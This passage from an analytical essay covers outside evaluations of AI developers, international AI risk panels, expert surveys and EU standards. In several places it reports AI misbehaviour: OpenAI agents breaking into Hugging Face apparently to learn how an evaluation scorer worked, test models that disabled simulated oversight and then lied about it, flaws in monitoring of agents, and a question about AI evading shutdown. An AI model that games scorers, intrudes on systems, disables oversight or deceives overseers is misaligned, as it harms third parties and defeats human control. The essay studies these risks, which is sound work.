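The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, the AI software company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. He said "talking to METR was my job" and that the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. The three wrote in a letter that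 Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI's risks or criticised OpenAI's conduct.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is true. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. A company may have good reason to keep the details of a leak confidential, but it would also have reason to be vague if there had been no leak. The Safety and Security Committee could have an independent lawyer read the file and publish a one-page conclusion on whether the evidence supported the dismissals.

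The researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned staff that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Whoever is right, an evaluator who interviews OpenAI's staff now has to consider that they may be careful about what they say.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work. It said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, and METR was among the four groups it signed up in November.

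### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

Evaluators have tried to agree on what a contract should contain. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. They cover the evaluator's independence, its access, and how openly it reports the circumstances of its work. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions of its pilot.

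Transluce's contract is uneven on these three subjects. Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no money, but OpenAI must approve every member of the team and may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Its access is narrow, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. The contract is excellent on openness, because Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat each refusal as weak evidence, which they cannot do when a report leaves a gap unexplained.

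Readers cannot tell from a minimum standard how thorough an evaluation was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The levels in between add access, time and independent checking. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

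Transluce's six weeks with selected models fit level 1. Apollo's pilot is longer and covers training and internal use, but it is limited to four agreed claims about agreed models, so it probably belongs at the upper end of level 1. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, since it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. None of these arrangements comes near level 4. All the evaluators work largely with records the developer keeps, and OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would struggle to prove a breach.

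### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR (2025) checked this conclusion using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game the review. Such a review could help a cooperative developer find honest mistakes but could not rule out deliberate concealment.

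METR (2026) next reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, reading an unredacted copy and assessing two successive versions. It promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final public version affected its opinions. Otherwise, a company could obtain a favourable review and then edit the text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

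The May 2026 review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* sets out some of the evidence, including material from the earlier sabotage review. METR had seen five passages missing from the public sabotage report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

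### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

In November METR returned to the automation of research, this time with far more data. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to records of training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

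METR gave very different weight to several kinds of evidence. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

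METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain. It listed reasons the estimate might be too high, such as an index made up of easily graded tasks and an unusually slow period before October 2025. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

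Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The difference between this statement and METR's finding could be small despite the apparent conflict, because the two figures measure different things. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without that extra help would be 1.2, so the extra help makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The true effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already used AI in the earlier period and two more months had passed.

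The disagreement about thresholds was clearer. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, by her reading of the review and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position under the policy.

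The redactions are the review's greatest weakness. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, which leaves the public having to trust METR more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a respectable reason, but it would apply to almost any good evidence on the subject. A second evaluator, such as AISI, could read the same unredacted material and state publicly whether it reached the same estimate. This would resemble the backchecks in Gujarat and would disclose nothing new.

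McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the new embedded programme. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's latest system card because it included unreleased models. Transluce could not have published a comparable finding from its work at OpenAI, because its terms there bar it from writing about unreleased models.

### Reviews at OpenAI and across four companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine internal records of what its agents had done. METR reported in late August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR could count the agents, but it had to infer their motive from what they wrote, which may not reveal why they acted. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced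 it to its own agents, so there is evidence of the attack that does not depend on OpenAI. METR's analysis does depend on OpenAI's records, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how well the company monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI computers never left the building. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted, and said they expected more transparency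 in future.

This pilot worked as an audit should, finding faults the company did not know about. But it also shows how little the public gains when the evaluator's only detailed report goes to the developer. A short follow-up visit to confirm the repairs would have helped outsiders more than several more pages about the original faults.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything, which suits risks that arise from internal use. Comparing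 four companies also helps an evaluator notice when one company's answers are unusual. The weakness is again that each company could withhold the private evidence needed to check a conclusion about itself.

Transluce's six weeks begin in December and Apollo's pilot will last four months, so neither has results yet. Apollo plans separate reports on what training rewarded and on how models behave in tests and internal use. In 2027, Transluce plans to do a more complete assessment and to examine how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model. That last subject could be the most informative, because testing is useless if nobody acts on bad results.

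### How independent the evaluators are

Payment is the easiest conflict of interest to avoid. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access and computing credits. It relies on donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times the yearly budget of the American government's centre, although the commitments may cover several years. A group with that much money can keep operating without a developer's goodwill, but it cannot buy access to a closed model if the developer refuses.

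Donors can have ties to developers too. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. He later joined Anthropic and co-wrote, with three others, the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025. The link is indirect, and METR became a separate organisation in 2023, but readers of that review would want to know about the link. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May 2026, which is good evidence that such ties do not control its findings.

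Owning shares creates a more direct interest. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, bought a small stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relayed, and Goodfire turned it down. Nobody has suggested that either interest affected Goodfire's work, but a company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

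People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Brundage. Former employees know where to look, and an evaluator without any would find it hard to understand a frontier training run. It is more worrying when someone on an evaluator's staff hopes to join the company next year. Evaluators could require a waiting period before such a move and disclose any shares their staff hold in AI companies. Transluce publishes an independence and transparency policy, which at least gives readers commitments to hold it to.

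Developers worry that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. These incidents are a good reason to require embedded staff to use company computers and pass security checks. They do not justify letting OpenAI reject an assessor for a conflict of interest without saying so, because a developer could treat past criticism as a conflict. Transluce could reduce this concern by reporting how many of its proposed staff OpenAI turned down.

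The evaluators' shared outlook is harder to deal with than any of these ties. METR, Apollo and Redwood all exist because their founders took seriously the possibility of losing control of AI, and their staff read each other's work. They may therefore make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be less informative, as with the evaluators who shared a blind spot. They may also neglect other dangers. OpenAI's first four assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none is about biological weapons.

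The November review gives little support to the most obvious suspicion, that people who fear rapid AI progress will tend to find it. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A finding that surprises the people who made it deserves more trust than one that confirms what they already thought. Still, they all interpreted the data from a similar starting point. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Faculty's staff may bring different assumptions. It would be even more useful to give the same unredacted evidence to a capable researcher who doubts that AI will automate research soon, and publish both interpretations.

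## Expert panels and surveys: how evidence becomes a shared judgement

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is speeding up came from one team with one company's data. A minister who wants to know what such findings show together needs someone to weigh them. Two international panels now do this for AI. They don't run their own tests, so they can't improve the evidence, but they can explain how strong it is and where specialists disagree about it. Surveys and forecasting exercises collect specialists' individual answers and measure how much they disagree.

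### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. He published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 30 writers produced it from evidence published before December 2025.

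Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers had to consider all these comments but could reject them.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair makes the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Government nominees advise him but cannot veto a sentence. If they still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report may not recommend policies.

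Because the field moves quickly, the rules also allow sources that no journal has reviewed, provided they are "high-quality", which the rules don't define. Requiring journal review would exclude nearly every system card and most of METR's work. Bengio and his team put an asterisk beside references that come mainly from AI companies, which is a useful warning that takes little effort.

The secretariat is a less obvious source of influence. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide it until the report has a long-term international home, and nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at AISI. The secretariat advises on the choice of writers and coordinates edits, so AISI helps to produce a report that cites its own tests. Nothing suggests that AISI has slanted the text, but moving the secretariat elsewhere would remove doubts about AISI's influence.

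Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 to keep up with events between editions. Even so, parts of the 2026 edition were already out of date when it was published. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, imply an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

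### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

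Governments vote on the panel's members but not on the text of its reports. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The panel first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and finished the preliminary report in three months, after one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. The report covers far more topics than the Safety Report does, including farming, education, languages and children's rights, but the Assembly barred the panel from examining military uses of AI.

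The report shows signs of haste. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body the claim covers only the United States and the starting year is 1940. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this, but the panel had not yet consulted outside experts widely. The list of members also gives their countries but not their employers, although some come from the private sector, whereas Bengio's other report includes affiliations.

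When the United Nations (2026) announced the report on 1 July, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the secretariat, said its findings on inequality were "independently verified". That claim is too strong, because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research. The panel plans to publish briefs on single subjects as they arise and its first comprehensive report in 2027.

### Loss of control in the two reports

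Both panels discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or losses. Specialists disagree about this risk more than about almost any other.

In about eight pages on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. On ability, they report that models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. They add that models showing such behaviour usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that agents lose track of long tasks. They conclude that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

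Experts disagree about how likely the risk is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite work from both camps and trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Knowing this, readers can at least tell which new evidence would matter.

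The United Nations panel is briefer and more alarmed. It wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but it did not present the arguments of experts who find the danger implausible. It gave bioweapons and jobs, but not loss of control, as examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It also cited a 2015 paper for the claim that reliable methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, but a paper that old cannot show what methods exist in 2026.

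Neither panel gave a probability or graded its confidence. The UN panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions would be true whether serious violations were very rare or very common. "Some experts", in the Safety Report, could mean one in 20 or half. Both reports came out before the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and models in an AISI test acted against real people. Those incidents were better evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory than most of what either panel had, though they were far from a permanent loss of control.

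### What the climate panel got right and wrong

The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. The UK government named it as an inspiration for the Safety Report's principles. IPCC authors write long chapters from published research and revise them twice, first after a review by experts and again after a review by experts and governments. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse any change that contradicts their chapters.

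| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A bureau elected by governments, from nominations |
| Who decides the wording | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus | Authors for the chapters, governments and authors for the summary |
| How members record dissent | Footnote or appendix for government nominees | General statement that members need not endorse every point | Governments can record objections |
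| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Five to eight years |

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to reject findings that its own delegates accepted. It also lets governments remove findings they dislike. In Berlin in April 2014, some governments feared how figures grouping countries' emissions by income would affect treaty negotiations, so delegates cut them from a summary. The material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

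Approval did not prevent the IPCC's best-known mistake. A chapter of its 2007 report rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high if warming continued. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's views. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. Delegates never debated the claim because it was not in the summary. The IPCC did not withdraw it until January 2010.

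The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage and that the editors had not made sure the authors dealt with their comments. It found the process successful overall, but recommended a stronger role for review editors, clearer labels for sources that had not been peer-reviewed, a conflict-of-interest policy, and limiting the chair's term to one assessment.

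The AI panels rely on unreviewed sources much more than the IPCC did, so they run a greater risk of errors like the IPCC's mistaken 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, marks company-written sources with an asterisk, but doesn't show whether anyone checked their claims. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If the International AI Safety Report did the same, readers could see which objections from governments or companies had changed the text.

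### How readers understand "very likely"

The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. It separately grades its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC's 2007 report for attaching high confidence to statements too vague to test, and advised the IPCC to give probabilities only where it had enough evidence.

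Readers often don't apply these definitions, even when they have them. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested this by giving volunteers in Illinois sentences from the IPCC's report and asking what probability each was meant to convey. The answers varied widely and were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even among volunteers who had the table of definitions. In 2014 the team found similar results among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In both studies, putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

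The error weakens both warnings and reassurances, because a reader may take "very likely" to mean 70% and worry too little, or take "very unlikely" to mean 30% and worry too much. AI panels could avoid some of these misreadings by giving numerical probabilities wherever they have a basis for them.

But the IPCC's scale would work badly for catastrophic risks even if everyone read it correctly. "Very unlikely" covers both a 9% chance and a 0.1% chance, which is 90 times smaller. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe model, release is justified only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%, and "very unlikely" covers chances on both sides of that limit. The IPCC has a term for chances below 1%, "exceptionally unlikely", but it would be too coarse for a risk that some experts put at one in a thousand and others at one in a million.

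### The argument for two tracks

Many politicians have called for an "IPCC for AI". In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that one body could not do everything expected of it. An assessment gains political legitimacy by involving many governments and covering the subjects they care about, but its scientific quality depends on speed, expertise and independence from those governments. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed a UN-led track for a broad assessment of AI's opportunities and risks, and a separate track, led by scientists, for the risks of advanced AI. The tracks could share evidence without waiting for each other.

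The current arrangement is roughly this one, with two panels that publish separate reports. Its weakness is that when the reports disagree, a government can quote the one it prefers. Two reports are still better than a single report from which diplomats have removed the disagreement, as long as each panel explains where it differs from the other. Neither panel has explained this for loss of control.

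The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested adding some political input to the UN process through an Advisory Council that could amend the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would also approve the final report, by two-thirds if consensus failed, and the report could include notes of dissent. Unlike at the IPCC, no single government could block a sentence, but a large bloc could still rewrite a scientific finding. Under the UN panel's actual arrangement, governments have no vote on the text, which protects the science better but gives them less reason to feel bound by the report.

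The most obvious reason not to copy the IPCC is speed, since companies would release and replace several generations of AI models during one assessment. Another is that AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their models, whereas climate researchers work mostly from public measurements. Adding rounds of review would not give a panel access to the companies' evidence.

The United Nations panel reports that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. If findings required consensus approval, either country could veto those about its own industry. Oil-producing states have a similar veto at the IPCC, which still reached strong conclusions but had decades to do so.

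### Objections to the panels and their members

Bengio chairs one of the two panels and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The UN panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including for its central idea that evidence arrives too late for the decisions that need it. It lists the Safety Report under two reference numbers, so someone counting sources would count it twice. When the two panels agree on such points, the second adds little support to the first.

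The field is small, and the UN panel's other 37 members are not among the Safety Report's writers or senior advisers. They could have rejected Bengio's views. A better safeguard would be to have different chairs and to bar each panel from citing the other for a factual claim when it could cite the original research. Following the InterAcademy Council's advice on term limits would eventually lead to different chairs.

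Opposition from Washington is harder to fix. The United States asked for the recorded vote on the UN panel. It objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It also declined to back the second Safety Report after supporting the first, and is not on the second report's list of nominating countries. America's allies voted for the UN panel, along with Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

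Americans still take part as individuals. Two sit on the UN panel, and many of the Safety Report's contributors work at American universities. Their participation helps make the findings reliable, but the findings are not yet a shared judgement because the US government, which has authority over most frontier developers, has not accepted either process. Line-by-line approval by governments would have helped little, since a government that denies the UN's authority to appoint a panel is unlikely to approve the panel's text.

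Other critics think the choice of experts decides the conclusion. People who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying one, and may then be the obvious people to appoint. The Safety Report's second edition also narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Readers could easily conclude that the omitted harms matter less.

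Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent academic critics of this outlook. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, no faster than organisations can adapt, and that its power depends on the systems people connect it to as well as on its intelligence. They expect ordinary measures, such as access controls, audits and resilient institutions, to contain most dangers. They warn that drastic policies meant to prevent a superintelligent AI from taking over could make society less resilient by concentrating power.

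Kapoor is one of the Safety Report's writers and Narayanan is a senior adviser, which is the best evidence against the charge that Bengio picked only people who agree with him. The section on loss of control describes their camp's views fairly. But Bengio made the final decisions about the text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism he accepted.

Selection could equally make a panel too cautious, because a group seeking wording that everyone will accept tends to drop the most worrying possibilities. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had more often underestimated than exaggerated the changes they predicted, partly because they did not want to seem dramatic. A report on AI could have both biases, with alarm influencing which subjects the panel covers and caution influencing what it writes about them, and the two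 would not necessarily cancel out.

### What thousands of researchers think

A survey avoids some of these problems, since respondents don't have to agree on wording and no chair chooses the answers. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 responded, or about 15%. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

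The survey team asked the question in three ways, each to different, randomly chosen respondents. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Reporting that range is more informative than writing "some experts".

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
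| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because humans could not control AI | 10% | 19% |

The last row describes only one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The figures therefore show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but not that its probability is 5% or 10%.

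Questions about timing had the same problem. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. The estimate for tasks was also not very stable, since it had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

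People who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond, though the invitation did not mention extinction. Publishing at a machine learning conference also may not qualify someone to predict how governments, armies and markets will react to new technology.

### How forecasts have compared with events

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, studies whose forecasts deserve attention. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants worked alone, then in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap barely narrowed over months of discussion.

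Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Several systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests, the superforecasters by more, despite their excellent records in forecasting politics and economics.

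The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term estimates of risk. A good short-term record is therefore little guide to whose long-term estimates are right, and underestimates on short-term questions do not show that a participant also underestimated the risk of extinction. Someone can be wrong about a mathematics contest and still be right that society will cope with better machines.

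The institute's current panel is meant to build a longer record. It began in 2025 with over 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, who regularly answer new questions alongside superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify, the AI had to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

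Experts who expect the same rate of AI progress can still disagree about its economic effects. The United Nations panel describes a separate exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters predicted American productivity growth. The median forecast was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9% or 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the variation was among forecasters who assumed the same rate of AI progress, so they disagreed mainly about how the economy would respond. Most of this disagreement would therefore remain even if a panel settled what models can do.

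Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. They argued in 2024 that a forecaster needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI, so the probabilities are personal judgements presented as numbers. This is a strong argument against using estimates such as 3% or 0.38% in a cost-benefit calculation, but a weaker one against using them to describe disagreement, because "I think it is implausible" is also a personal judgement and is less precise than a number.

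### What eight weeks of argument changed

In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, participants read each other's material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

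The worried group began with a median 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups could have agreed to a statement that such a catastrophe was "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, so doubts about how powerful AI would become did not explain the gap. The sceptics also took the distant future into account. When the organisers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong and how well people would respond. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted strong evidence before believing in something that had never happened. The worried group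 thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on those who called it safe.

The most useful question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups would worry more if this happened, but not enough to bring their views together. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% and then raised that estimate tenfold would still put it at only 1.2%. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

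The medians are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers had chosen them for their strong views. The exercise also took an unusual amount of time, so a panel could not repeat it for every risk. But it produced a list of observable events, and each side said in advance how much each event would change its view. Neither international report contains such a list. A panel could commission one for its two or three most disputed subjects and report in each new edition which of the events had happened.

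## Standards and laws in use: where formal rules fall short

A panel can describe a risk well without obliging anyone to act on it. Governments create obligations by passing laws, and they often leave the technical details to standards organisations. Most rules for frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, so the clearest evidence so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software, a simpler technology that raises many of the same problems.

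### How Europe writes an AI standard

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. Many of these duties are vague. For example, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't define acceptable. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations from 34 European countries, to work out the details of ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

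A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards in five working groups. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, says anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body. After the committee deals with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The European Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, companies that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume they comply unless there is evidence they don't. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess themselves, so outsiders may never see how a company interpreted a vague passage.

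JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, who promise not to reveal one another's identities, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched for them online, largely on LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 78 (55%) worked for corporations or consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. The committee has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so this count covers less than half of them, and consultants may be more likely than trade unionists to advertise their work on LinkedIn. But the Commission accepted that industry has a majority, and defended this because standards are highly technical. That defence has some merit, since few people outside companies know how to build these systems.

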